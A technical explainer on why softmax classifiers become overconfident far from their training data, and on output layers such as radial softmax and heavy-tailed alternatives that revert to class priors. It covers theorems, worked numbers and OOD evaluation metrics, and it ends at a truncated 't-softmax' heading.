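# Output layers that revert to class priors far from training data and match softmax near it

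## Why softmax classifiers grow confident far from their training data

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and assigns a probability to each of K classes. In a neural network classifier, most of the layers turn the input into a vector of numbers called features, and the last part, the head, turns the features into class probabilities. The head usually ends in a function called softmax. Softmax works well on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can still put nearly all of the probability on one class when an input resembles nothing in that data.

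Several proposed output layers are designed to act like softmax near the training data and to fall back to the class priors far from it. The class priors, π_1 to π_K, are the shares of the classes in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the scans in a training set show healthy tissue and 10% show a tumour. For a new scan with no features the classifier can use, it would output 0.9 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for a tumour. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, use the name "optimal constant solution" for the best prediction that ignores the input. Under the usual training loss for classifiers, it equals the class priors.

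### From class scores to probabilities

For each class i the network computes a class score z_i, also known as a logit, which can be any real number. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so only the differences between scores affect the results. With two classes, the formula reduces to p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))). If the scores are x and −x, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at x = 1, 0.98 at x = 2, 0.99995 at x = 5, and about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ at x = 10. This leveling off near 1 is called saturation. Once the scores differ by more than a few units, each further unit of difference divides the second class's probability by about 2.7.

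A classifier's confidence is its largest class probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed misplaced high confidence to softmax's fast-growing exponential. Their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, averaged 91% confidence on random Gaussian noise.

Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for an example whose true class is y, averaged over the training set. With two classes, the loss for each example is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the true class's score minus the other class's score. This loss keeps falling as d grows and never reaches zero, so a network can always reduce it by widening the gap, even on examples it already classifies correctly. The loss includes only the training examples, so the scores far from them depend on how the network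 extrapolates.

Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities on the training distribution, which is the main reason for pairing it with softmax. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80%. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence and average the differences between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. The result depends on which inputs are tested, so good calibration on held-out data from the training distribution does not guarantee good calibration on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution.

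### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the softmax confidence of ReLU networks, a very common family, tends to 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost every direction. A ReLU network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds an offset, and applies max(0, t) to every number t in the result. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU, and max or average pooling.

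The proof first shows that a ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that it is affine on each of finitely many regions that tile the input space. Each ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds an offset, and a chain of such layers is equivalent to a single one. The class scores are then z = Vx + a, for some matrix V with one row per class and some vector a. Each pattern holds on a convex region with flat faces, and there are finitely many patterns because the network has finitely many units.

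For an input x, the point αx moves outwards along a straight ray as α grows. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

From there on, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its inner product with x. Each score is linear in α, so the class with the largest slope eventually has the highest score. Its margin over the others then grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The offsets a_k only delay this. For example, if class A's score gains 0.5 on class B's for each unit of α but starts 4 behind, the two tie at α = 8. At α = 20 class A has a probability of 0.998, and at α = 40 its probability is within about 10⁻⁷ of 1.

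The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region. If two classes have identical rows, the difference between their scores stays constant, so if both score above the other classes, they keep sharing the probability. The condition also fails in a region where every unit of some layer is off, because V is then zero and the scores are constant. Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very weak for a normally trained network, and add that nobody knows how to make training violate it on purpose. Even where the condition holds, two different rows can tie for the steepest slope along some rays. These rays form a set of measure zero, which is why the theorem includes the word "almost".

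A classifier's far-field value is the set of class probabilities it approaches as the input moves infinitely far from the data. For a ReLU network with softmax, this value is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and which class gets probability 1 depends only on the direction in which the input moves. This holds whether or not the training set contained any examples in that distant region.

Softmax classifiers can become extremely confident even at modest distances from their training data. In *Radial Softmax* (2020), a master's thesis that proposes one of the replacements for softmax, Vagel trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units on 2,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, roughly within the unit square. Near the point (3.75, 3.75), the two class scores were about 100 and −100, which gives the losing class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Hein and colleagues multiplied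 images of random noise by a growing factor until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers).

Real inputs rarely grow in every coordinate at once. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that scaling a single feature is enough, provided that in the final region every class score responds to that feature and no two respond at the same rate. They also proved that when several networks are averaged, uncertainty settles at a fixed level, not necessarily a low one, instead of continuing to rise with distance. Hoffmann and Klein extended the theorem to any subset of the inputs. Their example is a network that predicts the stage of Alzheimer's disease from a brain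 scan and a date. If the network is trained on patients observed between 2005 and 2008 and then given a scan from 2025, only the date lies far outside the training range. The proof absorbs the unscaled inputs into the first layer's offset, which leaves a smaller network to which the original theorem applies. Strictly, the rows of V must then differ in the columns for the scaled inputs, because if two class scores respond identically to time, the difference between them stays constant.

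### Why adjusting the output afterwards does not help

A common fix for overconfidence is to divide all scores by a fixed number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This can improve calibration near the data. Far away, the gap between scores still grows without limit, only T times more slowly. With T = 10, confidence reaches a given level at roughly ten times the distance.

A reject option, which makes the classifier abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, also fails because a probability that tends to 1 eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Rejecting the most confident predictions instead would discard the clearest examples of each class along with the far inputs.

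Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem, and they cite radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, as classifiers without it. However, their proof does not rule out the smaller change of replacing only the output function. The proof uses softmax only at the last step, where it converts a widening gap between scores into near-certainty, so the theorem does not cover an output function that treats very large scores differently.

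### Smooth activations and normalisation

Many current networks do not use ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorem does not extend automatically to smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Ulmer and Cinà had left GELU as an open question. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to fit x² between −3 and 3, and 14 of them kept growing in both directions. In a network with 64 hidden units, the slopes far from the training data were −5.93 on the left and 5.50 on the right. A single GELU unit is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones, but these 14 networks contained units with input weights of both signs, so some units were active on each side. The 15th network had only positive input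 weights and flattened out on the left.

These were regression networks with a single input, and Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to unbounded outputs without normalisation layers, noting that softmax probabilities cannot diverge. But a classifier's class scores are also unbounded outputs. If the scores grow linearly at different rates, the last step of the theorem's proof still holds, and the softmax probabilities saturate as the scores diverge.

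Normalisation is a more serious limit on the theorem. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the mean from a vector of d numbers and divides by their standard deviation. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) shows in a short calculation that the squared length of the result is at most d for any input, so class scores computed from it with fixed weights are bounded. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded over the whole input space. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, does not impose such a bound, because at test time it is a fixed scaling and shift and the network remains piecewise affine.

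Bounded scores prevent confidence from approaching exactly 1 in the limit, but it can still be extreme. For example, with 768 normalised features, the feature vector can have length √768, about 27.7. If two classes have weight vectors that differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their scores can also reach 27.7, which leaves the losing class with a probability of about 10⁻¹². Neither result implies that the limit is close to the class priors.

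### Two meanings of "far"

In the theorem, "far" describes inputs scaled without limit. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use the word for unfamiliar images whose pixel intensities stay within fixed bounds. A photograph of a horse is far from a training set of digits in this sense, even though the pixels of both lie between 0 and 1. A ray leaves that range after a short distance, perhaps long before it reaches its final region, and Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not directly apply to such images. It applies more directly to quantities with no natural upper limit, such as dates, prices or laboratory readings.

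Softmax classifiers can make confident errors even within the valid pixel range. When Hein and colleagues projected their scaled-up noise images back to pixel values between 0 and 1, normally trained networks still assigned confidence above 95% to between 98.7% and 99.9% of them. How often such errors occur on images that users would encounter has to be measured. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence often falls on real OOD inputs, as did Kang and colleagues. An output layer proven to approach a particular value far from the training data may therefore not help when a digit classifier is shown a horse, and good results on such images are not evidence of how the layer behaves in the limit.

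### Three measures of behaviour on OOD inputs

Most experiments concern the second kind of distance and report the same three metrics. Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a dataset, which should be high on in-distribution data and low on OOD data. The other two metrics treat the classifier as a detector that accepts an input as in-distribution when its confidence exceeds a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of in-distribution inputs accepted) against the false positive rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted) for all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%.

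The results of Hein and colleagues for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network show how the measures relate:

| Test data | MMC | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | – | – |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.783 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.818 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 1.000 |

The network is more confident on one of its own test images than on a house number 85% of the time. But a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

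Papers differ on which inputs they count as positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses in-distribution inputs, as above, while *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses OOD inputs. Under the second convention, FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The choice doesn't change the AUROC, but FPR@95 figures can't be compared across the two conventions.

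AUROC and FPR@95 also depend only on how confidence ranks the inputs. A head that shrinks all confidences towards 1/K with the same increasing function lowers MMC on OOD data but leaves AUROC and FPR@95 unchanged. Conversely, a head that gives every familiar input a confidence of 0.99 and every unfamiliar one 0.98 has a perfect AUROC but is still badly overconfident. All three measures use only the largest probability, so none of them can establish that the full set of probabilities has returned to the class priors.

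## Four requirements for an output layer, and the function built to meet them

Vagel had two goals for a replacement for softmax. Models trained with it should perform about as well as softmax models on in-distribution data, and on OOD inputs they should output approximately the class priors. Vagel then set four requirements for the output function, which takes the class scores z_1 to z_K and returns the probabilities s_1 to s_K:

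1. Valid probabilities: every s_i lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1.
2. A peak at zero: with the other scores fixed, s_i is highest at z_i = 0, takes the same value at z_i and −z_i, and strictly decreases as z_i moves away from zero.
3. Prior reversion: when every score is far enough from zero, each s_i is as close as desired to π_i, whether or not the scores resemble one another.
4. A chosen cap: the highest value that s_i can approach is M_i, which the designer can set anywhere between π_i and 1.

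These requirements concern the scores because the output function has no access to the input. They make the output revert to the class priors far from the data only if every score moves away from zero as the input moves away from the data. In a ReLU network, each score eventually changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a ray, so this happens in every direction where none of those rates is zero.

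None of the requirements covers matching softmax on in-distribution data, so a function could meet all of them and still give quite different probabilities from softmax near the training points.

### Where softmax and other functions fall short

Softmax gives valid probabilities but fails the other three requirements. Its probability for a class keeps rising with that class's score, so it has no peak at zero. With two classes, scores of 100 and −100 are both far from zero, but softmax gives the first class a probability of almost 1 instead of its prior. If both scores are 100, each class gets 0.5, even when the priors are 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of any class can also get arbitrarily close to 1, so the designer cannot set a lower cap.

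Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, compare several other ways to turn scores into probabilities. One divides each score by the sum of the scores, which does not give valid probabilities when some scores are negative. Another, spherical softmax, divides each squared score by the sum of the squares. It is symmetric around zero, but a class's probability is lowest instead of highest when its score is zero, and it is undefined when all the scores are zero.

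In softmax, a high score is evidence for the class. Under Vagel's requirements, the peak is at zero, so the score works more like a signed distance from the class, with zero as the best possible match.

This conflicts with two of the properties Laha and colleagues say such a function should have. One is monotonicity, meaning that a class with a higher score never gets a lower probability. If two classes both have a score of 0, monotonicity requires each to get 0.5. If the function has a peak at zero, raising the first score to 10 must lower that class's probability, but monotonicity requires it to stay at 0.5 or above.

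The other property is translation invariance, meaning that adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the output. Softmax has it, but no useful classifier can combine it with prior reversion. Adding a large enough constant moves every score far from zero, where the output must be close to the priors. With translation invariance, the output must have been just as close to the priors before the addition. This would hold for every set of scores, so the classifier would ignore its input.

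Laha and colleagues also have doubts about translation invariance. They argue that scores of 100 and 101 should give probabilities nearer to 0.5 each than scores of 0 and 1 do, because 100 and 101 are relatively close together. Softmax gives 0.27 and 0.73 for both pairs. Their argument leads them towards functions that give the same output when all scores are multiplied by a constant. With equal priors, Vagel's requirements also lead to about 0.5 each for 100 and 101, but only because both scores are far from zero, so the result would be the same for 100 and 200.

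### Why the function needs a floor

The requirements determine most of the function's shape. Suppose that, as in softmax, each class has a positive term t_i that depends only on its own score, and s_i is t_i divided by the sum of all the terms. The probabilities are then positive and sum to one. If C is the sum of the other classes' terms, then s_i = t_i / (t_i + C) = 1 − C / (t_i + C). When C is fixed, s_i rises with t_i, so s_i can have a symmetric peak at zero only if t_i has one too.

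Prior reversion requires the terms t_i to level off at positive values proportional to the class priors as the scores move away from zero. Since s_1/s_2 = t_1/t_2, this ratio must be close to π_1/π_2 whenever all the scores are far from zero. Suppose z_2 stays fixed far from zero while z_1 moves further out. If t_1 fell towards zero, the ratio would too, instead of staying near π_1/π_2.

Without a floor, even a function with the right peak can saturate. For example, if t_i = exp(−|z_i|), then scores of 50 and 60 give the first class about 22,000 times the probability of the second, although both scores are far from zero. Vagel's function, called radial softmax, places an exponential peak on a constant floor:

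s_i = (exp(c_i − |z_i|) + exp(b_i)) / Σ_j (exp(c_j − |z_j|) + exp(b_j))

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes j. The parameter b_i sets the floor for class i, and c_i sets the height of the peak above it.

To give the classes the right far-field value, set b_i = ln π_i. The floors are then the class priors themselves, and they sum to 1. Let S be the sum of the peak terms, exp(c_1 − |z_1|) + … + exp(c_K − |z_K|). The formula becomes

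s_i = (exp(c_i − |z_i|) + π_i) / (S + 1)

The outputs are valid probabilities because each is a positive term divided by the sum of all the terms. Each s_i peaks at z_i = 0 because it increases with its class's term, which strictly decreases as |z_i| grows.

For prior reversion, subtract π_i from both sides:

s_i − π_i = (exp(c_i − |z_i|) − π_i S) / (S + 1)

The numerator lies between −S and S, so s_i differs from π_i by less than S. If every score is more than R from zero, S is less than exp(−R) times the sum of the exp(c_j). So for any tolerance ε, setting R = ln(Σ_j exp(c_j) / ε) keeps every s_i within ε of π_i. Vagel's proof bounds each term separately and reaches the same conclusion, but does not give R explicitly.

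For the cap, s_i is largest when its own term is as large as possible and the others are as small as possible. Its own term has a maximum of exp(c_i) + π_i, at z_i = 0. The other terms approach their floors as their scores move away from zero, and those floors add up to 1 − π_i. The highest value that s_i can approach is therefore

M_i = (exp(c_i) + π_i) / (exp(c_i) + 1)

Solving for c_i gives Vagel's setting, c_i = ln((M_i − π_i) / (1 − M_i)). It works for any M_i strictly between π_i and 1, and the designer can choose each class's cap independently. The function never reaches the cap, because the other scores are finite.

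These proofs use only the fact that exp(−|z|) is symmetric and falls strictly from 1 towards 0, so a peak with a different shape, such as a bell curve, would meet all four requirements. The exponential has the advantage of a close algebraic link to softmax.

### Setting the floors and caps

With ten equally common classes, each with a cap of 0.99, exp(c_i) = (0.99 − 0.1) / 0.01 = 89 for every class. If one class has a score of 0, its term is 89 + 0.1 = 89.1. If the other nine scores are 5 away from zero, each of their terms is 89 × exp(−5) + 0.1, or about 0.70, and the top class has a probability of about 0.934. If they are 10 away, each of their terms is about 0.104, and the probability rises to about 0.990. To make a confident prediction, the network therefore has to move the scores of all the wrong classes well away from zero. By the formula for R, all ten probabilities are within 0.01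 of their priors once every score is more than 11.4 from zero.

Adding the same constant d to every b_i and c_i multiplies every term by exp(d), which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The floors therefore only need to be proportional to the priors, and the height of the peaks matters only relative to the floors. Far from the training data, the probability of class i is exp(b_i) / Σ_j exp(b_j) for any choice of parameters.

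This is why it makes no difference whether training starts with every b_i and c_i at 0, as in Vagel's code, or at 1, as in the thesis's description of the experiments. Either way, a class at its peak has twice the floor value, so its initial cap is 2/(K + 1), which is 0.67 for two classes, 0.18 for ten, and 0.02 for a hundred. Unless the designer sets better starting values, training has to raise the caps before the classifier can make confident predictions.

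When the caps are equal but the priors are not, radial softmax gives rarer classes higher probabilities if all the scores are zero. Suppose again that 90% of the training scans show healthy tissue and 10% a tumour, and that both caps are 0.99. Then exp(c_i) is 9 for healthy tissue and 89 for a tumour, because the common class has a higher floor and needs a smaller peak to reach the same cap. When both scores are zero, healthy tissue gets a probability of 0.1 and a tumour 0.9, which reverses the priors. In general, equal caps and zero scores give class i a probability of (1 − π_i) / (K − 1).

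Unfamiliar inputs could plausibly produce such scores. Kang and colleagues found that OOD inputs tend to give smaller features than in-distribution ones, so the network's output depends mainly on its constant offsets. If those offsets leave the scores near zero, every class is near its peak and the output is not guaranteed to revert to the priors. One remedy is to make exp(c_i) proportional to π_i, so that the output equals the priors both when all the scores are zero and when they are all far from zero. However, this lowers the cap for rare classes. With exp(c_i) = 1,000π_i, for example, the cap is 0.9999 for healthy tissue and 0.991 for a tumour.

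### A mixture of a classifier and the priors

Radial softmax is a weighted average of an ordinary softmax classifier and the class priors. Let q_i = exp(c_i − |z_i|) / S. These are the probabilities that softmax would give for the scores c_i − |z_i|. With floors equal to the priors, splitting the fraction for s_i into its two parts gives

s_i = (S / (S + 1)) q_i + (1 / (S + 1)) π_i = λq_i + (1 − λ)π_i, where λ = S / (S + 1)

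The weight λ is close to 1 when at least one peak term is large, and close to 0 when all of them are small. Softmax loses this distinction because dividing by S leaves only the relative sizes of the terms. The floor restores it by providing a fixed value to compare the terms with.

The next table uses the same ten classes with caps of 0.99. The first class's score moves away from its peak while the other nine scores stay at a distance of 10 from zero.

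| Score of the first class | q_1 (no floor) | Weight λ | s_1 (radial softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9996 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.389 | 0.428 |
| 8 | 0.451 | 0.062 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.100 |

When the first class's score is 5, it is still much nearer to zero than the other scores, so q gives that class 94%. But the class's peak term is only 0.6, less than the combined floor of 1, so most of the weight has moved to the priors.

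Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, use a mixture of the same form, but with equal probabilities for all classes instead of the priors. They use the rules of probability to write the probability of a class as the sum of two products. The first is the probability of the class given an in-distribution input, times the probability that the input is in-distribution, and the second is the corresponding product for an OOD input. They estimate the weights with separate density models for in-distribution and OOD inputs. Radial softmax has no such density models, and its formula does not ensure that λ is a calibrated probability that the input is in-distribution.

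Mixing in unequal priors can change which class is ranked first, although Meinke and Hein point out that mixing in equal probabilities never does. If the priors are 0.9 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for a tumour, and q gives a scan a 0.7 chance of showing a tumour, the mixture with λ = 0.5 gives 0.4, and the predicted class switches to healthy tissue. For this scan, the switch happens whenever λ is below two thirds. Prior reversion can therefore reduce accuracy as well as confidence if λ is too low on in-distribution inputs.

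How well λ could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs depends on S, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) tested the corresponding quantity in ordinary softmax networks. The paper took the logarithm of softmax's denominator, Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the negative of what it calls the free energy, and treated inputs with low values as OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets fell from 0.510 with softmax confidence to 0.330. However, AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852 on images of textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on SVHN. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still counts the method among the effective ways to detect OOD inputs without retraining the classifier. These results suggest that the size of the denominator often helps distinguish familiar from unfamiliar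 inputs, but radial softmax folds and retrains the scores, which may change how much it helps.

### Why training weakens the floor

When training sets the mixture's parameters, the loss for an example of class y is −log(λq_y + (1 − λ)π_y). Raising λ reduces this loss whenever q_y is greater than π_y, which is true of nearly all examples once the classifier works well. Training can raise λ by making the peaks higher relative to the floors, whether or not this helps on other inputs. Few training examples lie where the floors dominate, so training also does little to keep the floors in proportion to the priors.

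By default, Vagel's code trains both sets of parameters, b_i and c_i. In one toy experiment with two equally common classes, the learned b_i implied far-field values of about 0.01 and 0.99. Fixing b_i = ln π_i guarantees the right far-field values, but the peaks can still grow unless the designer also fixes c_i.

Możejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018) analysed a similar problem in *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*. Their function adds a constant, exp(a), to softmax's denominator but not to any class's numerator. Each class gets its softmax probability multiplied by a "certainty factor", Σ_j exp(z_j) / (Σ_j exp(z_j) + exp(a)), which has the same form as λ. The remaining probability goes to an extra output that represents uncertainty. Dividing that remainder among the classes in proportion to their priors would give the mixture above.

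Możejko and colleagues showed that training can weaken the constant's effect by adding the same amount to every class's offset in the final layer. This raises the certainty factor for every input without changing the softmax probabilities, and therefore without changing the classification loss. To prevent this, they removed the offsets. They also gave the preceding layer bump-shaped activation functions, so that inputs outside a limited region produce features near zero. For such inputs, the certainty factor approaches K / (K + exp(a)), which is 0.79 with ten classes and a = 1, the value used in their experiments. In a mixture with the priors, giving the softmax output a weight that high would leave it mostly unchanged, so the constant has to be large enough to outweigh K classes with scores of zero.

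### Matching softmax over a chosen range of scores

Radial softmax can reproduce softmax almost exactly near the data if the scores are shifted suitably. Let z_i be the scores of an ordinary softmax classifier, and let A be a level above the scores it normally produces. The inputs to radial softmax are then z_i − A, every c_i is A, and the floors are κπ_i, where κ is a positive number that sets their total size. In the original notation, b_i = ln(κπ_i).

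When z_i is at most A, its distance from the peak is A − z_i. The peak term is then exp(A − (A − z_i)) = exp(z_i), the same as in softmax. So wherever all the original scores are at most A,

s_i = (exp(z_i) + κπ_i) / (Σ_j exp(z_j) + κ)

Within this range, a higher score again means more evidence for a class. The weight on softmax is λ = S / (S + κ), where S is now softmax's denominator, Σ_j exp(z_j). The output differs from softmax by at most 1 − λ = κ / (S + κ). Since S is at least the exponential of the highest score, the difference is less than ε whenever the highest score is at least ln(κ/ε).

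Above A, the peak term becomes exp(2A − z_i), which falls as the score rises. Without this fold, a score that keeps growing along a ray would eventually outweigh any constant floor, causing the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid this by adding an extra class whose score depends on the squares of the features, so that it outgrows the ordinary scores. Radial softmax instead keeps the floor constant and makes the ordinary terms shrink.

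The output is within ε of the priors when every peak term is at most εκ/K, because the K terms then sum to at most εκ. This happens when every original score is either below ln(εκ/K) or above 2A + ln(K/(εκ)). The table gives these ranges for ten classes and ε = 0.01. The middle column assumes that no score exceeds A.

| Settings | Within 0.01 of softmax if the highest score is | Within 0.01 of the priors if every score is |
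|---|---|---|
| A = 10, κ = 1 | between 4.6 and 10 | below −6.9 or above 26.9 |
| A = 10, κ = 0.01 | between 0 and 10 | below −11.5 or above 31.5 |
| A = 20, κ = 1 | between 4.6 and 20 | below −6.9 or above 46.9 |

A smaller κ brings the output closer to softmax, but scores must then move further in either direction before the output reverts to the priors. A larger A extends the match to higher scores. Each unit added to A also delays reversion on that side by two units, because the function's rise to its peak and its fall from it each become one unit longer.

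The output stays within ε of softmax when the highest score is between ln(κ/ε) and A, a range of width w = A − ln κ − ln(1/ε). The output is within ε of the priors once every score is at least A − ln κ + ln(K/ε) away from A. This distance equals w + ln(K/ε²), so widening the softmax range by one unit increases the distance by one unit. For ten classes and a tolerance of 0.01, the fixed term ln(K/ε²) is about 11.5. These bounds are sufficient conditions, so the output can revert to the priors at a somewhat shorter distance.

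The cap depends on the same difference A − ln κ, which plays the role of c_i when the floors sum to 1. With A = 10 and κ = 1, the cap for ten equal classes is 0.99996. A cap of 0.99 means a difference of about 4.5, which is too small to guarantee agreement within 0.01 over any range. A designer who wants an output almost identical to softmax near the data must therefore accept a cap very close to 1.

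Suitable values of A and κ also depend on the typical size of a network's scores, which softmax training does not fix because adding a constant to every score leaves softmax's output unchanged. For example, a CIFAR-10 network tested by Liu and colleagues had a softmax confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number from SVHN, but the logarithm of the softmax denominator was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. With A = 12 and κ = 1, the floor would hardly change either prediction. With κ = exp(9), or about 8,100, λ would be 0.90 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.13 for the house number. Given equal priors, their confidences would fall to about 0.91 and 0.22.

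## Output functions with slowly decaying tails

Radial softmax needs a floor because the ratios between its exponential peak terms can stay large far from zero. Another family of output functions needs no floor because its class terms fall so slowly with distance that the ratios between them approach 1. Antonello and Garner (2020), in *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness*, and Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, attribute softmax's overconfidence to its exponential and replace the exponential with a term that falls as a power of the distance. Both papers start from a model of the data for which softmax gives exactly the right probabilities.

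### Softmax as the answer for Gaussian classes

Let h be the feature vector that the network passes to its head. Suppose that the feature vectors of class i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i, and that all classes share one covariance matrix, whose inverse is Q. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class i given h is

p_i = π_i exp(−½ (h − μ_i)ᵀQ(h − μ_i)) / Σ_j π_j exp(−½ (h − μ_j)ᵀQ(h − μ_j))

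The exponent expands into three parts:

−½ hᵀQh + μ_iᵀQh − ½ μ_iᵀQμ_i

The first part is the same for every class, so it cancels. This leaves softmax with the scores z_i = w_iᵀh + b_i, where w_i = Qμ_i and b_i = ln π_i − ½ μ_iᵀQμ_i, which is an ordinary linear final layer. Antonello and Garner, who take the derivation from a 1990 chapter by Bridle, point out that w_i and b_i need not be linked this way in a trained network, so the Gaussian interpretation usually fails for real networks.

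Wang and Loog give a version that holds for any set of scores. They place a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction at each of the K unit vectors e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a score vector z, ‖z − e_i‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z_i + 1, so exp(−½‖z − e_i‖²) equals exp(z_i) times a factor that all classes share. Softmax therefore treats the score vector as a draw from one of K Gaussian classes centred on the unit vectors.

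A Gaussian falls very quickly with distance, but dividing by the sum of the terms can still give one class a probability near 1 at points far from every class. Take two equally common classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. At h = 10, their exponential terms are about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Under this model, either class would almost never produce such a point, but the second term is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times the first, so normalisation gives the second class a probability within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. The logarithm of the ratio is 2h, which grows without limit, just like the gap between scores in a ReLU network.

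### When the ratios level off

Decay alone is therefore not enough; the terms must also decay slowly. Let d_i be the distance from h to the centre of class i, and let the class's term be exp(g(d_i)), where g is a decreasing function shared by all classes. With equal priors, the log odds between classes i and j are g(d_i) − g(d_j). By the triangle inequality, d_i and d_j differ by at most the distance between the two centres, however far away h is. The log odds are therefore at most, in magnitude, that distance times the steepest slope of g between d_i and d_j. If the slope of g approaches zero at large distances, the log odds do too, and all K classes approach the same probability.

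The next table applies this to two equally common classes whose centres are 1 apart. The feature vector lies on the line through the centres, a distance R beyond the nearer one. The last three columns give the nearer class's probability.

| Class term | Slope of its logarithm | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−d²/2), Gaussian | −d | 0.82 | 0.99997 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁴⁴ |
| exp(−d) | −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
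| 1/d² | −2/d | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.505 |

The logarithm of the Gaussian gets steeper with distance, so one class ends up with a probability near 1. The logarithm of the plain exponential has a constant slope, so the probabilities stay at a level that depends on the direction and on the spacing of the centres. Of the three functions, only the power of d has a logarithm whose slope shrinks toward zero as distance grows.

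The exponential is thus only part of the problem. A term such as exp(−√d) uses an exponential but still reverts to the class priors, because √d flattens as d grows. A polynomial doesn't help if it acts on linear scores instead of distances. Spherical softmax, for example, gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for scores of 1 and 2, and the same probabilities for 100 and 200, so it doesn't revert as the scores grow.

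Wang and Loog also require the terms of all classes to fall as the same power of d. If one term falls as 1/d² and another as 1/d⁴, their ratio grows as d², and the first class ends up with all the probability. The widths must match as well. The density of a Cauchy distribution falls as 1/d², and doubling its width doubles the height of its tail. Two equally common classes with widths of 2 and 1 therefore approach probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each.

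Both papers assume equal priors, which makes the far-field value 1/K for every class. Keeping the factor π_i from Bayes' theorem in front of each term gives the class priors instead, because the ratio between two classes then approaches π_i/π_j. Softmax contains the same factor, as the ln π_i in b_i, but the widening gap between the scores outweighs it. With terms of 1/d² and priors of 0.9 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for a tumour, a scan on the tumour side of the two centres has a tumour probability of 0.12 at R = 10 and 0.102 at R = 100. The factors must stay fixed during training, because learned factors could drift away from the priors, as the learned floors did in the toy experiment by Vagel.

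### t-softmax

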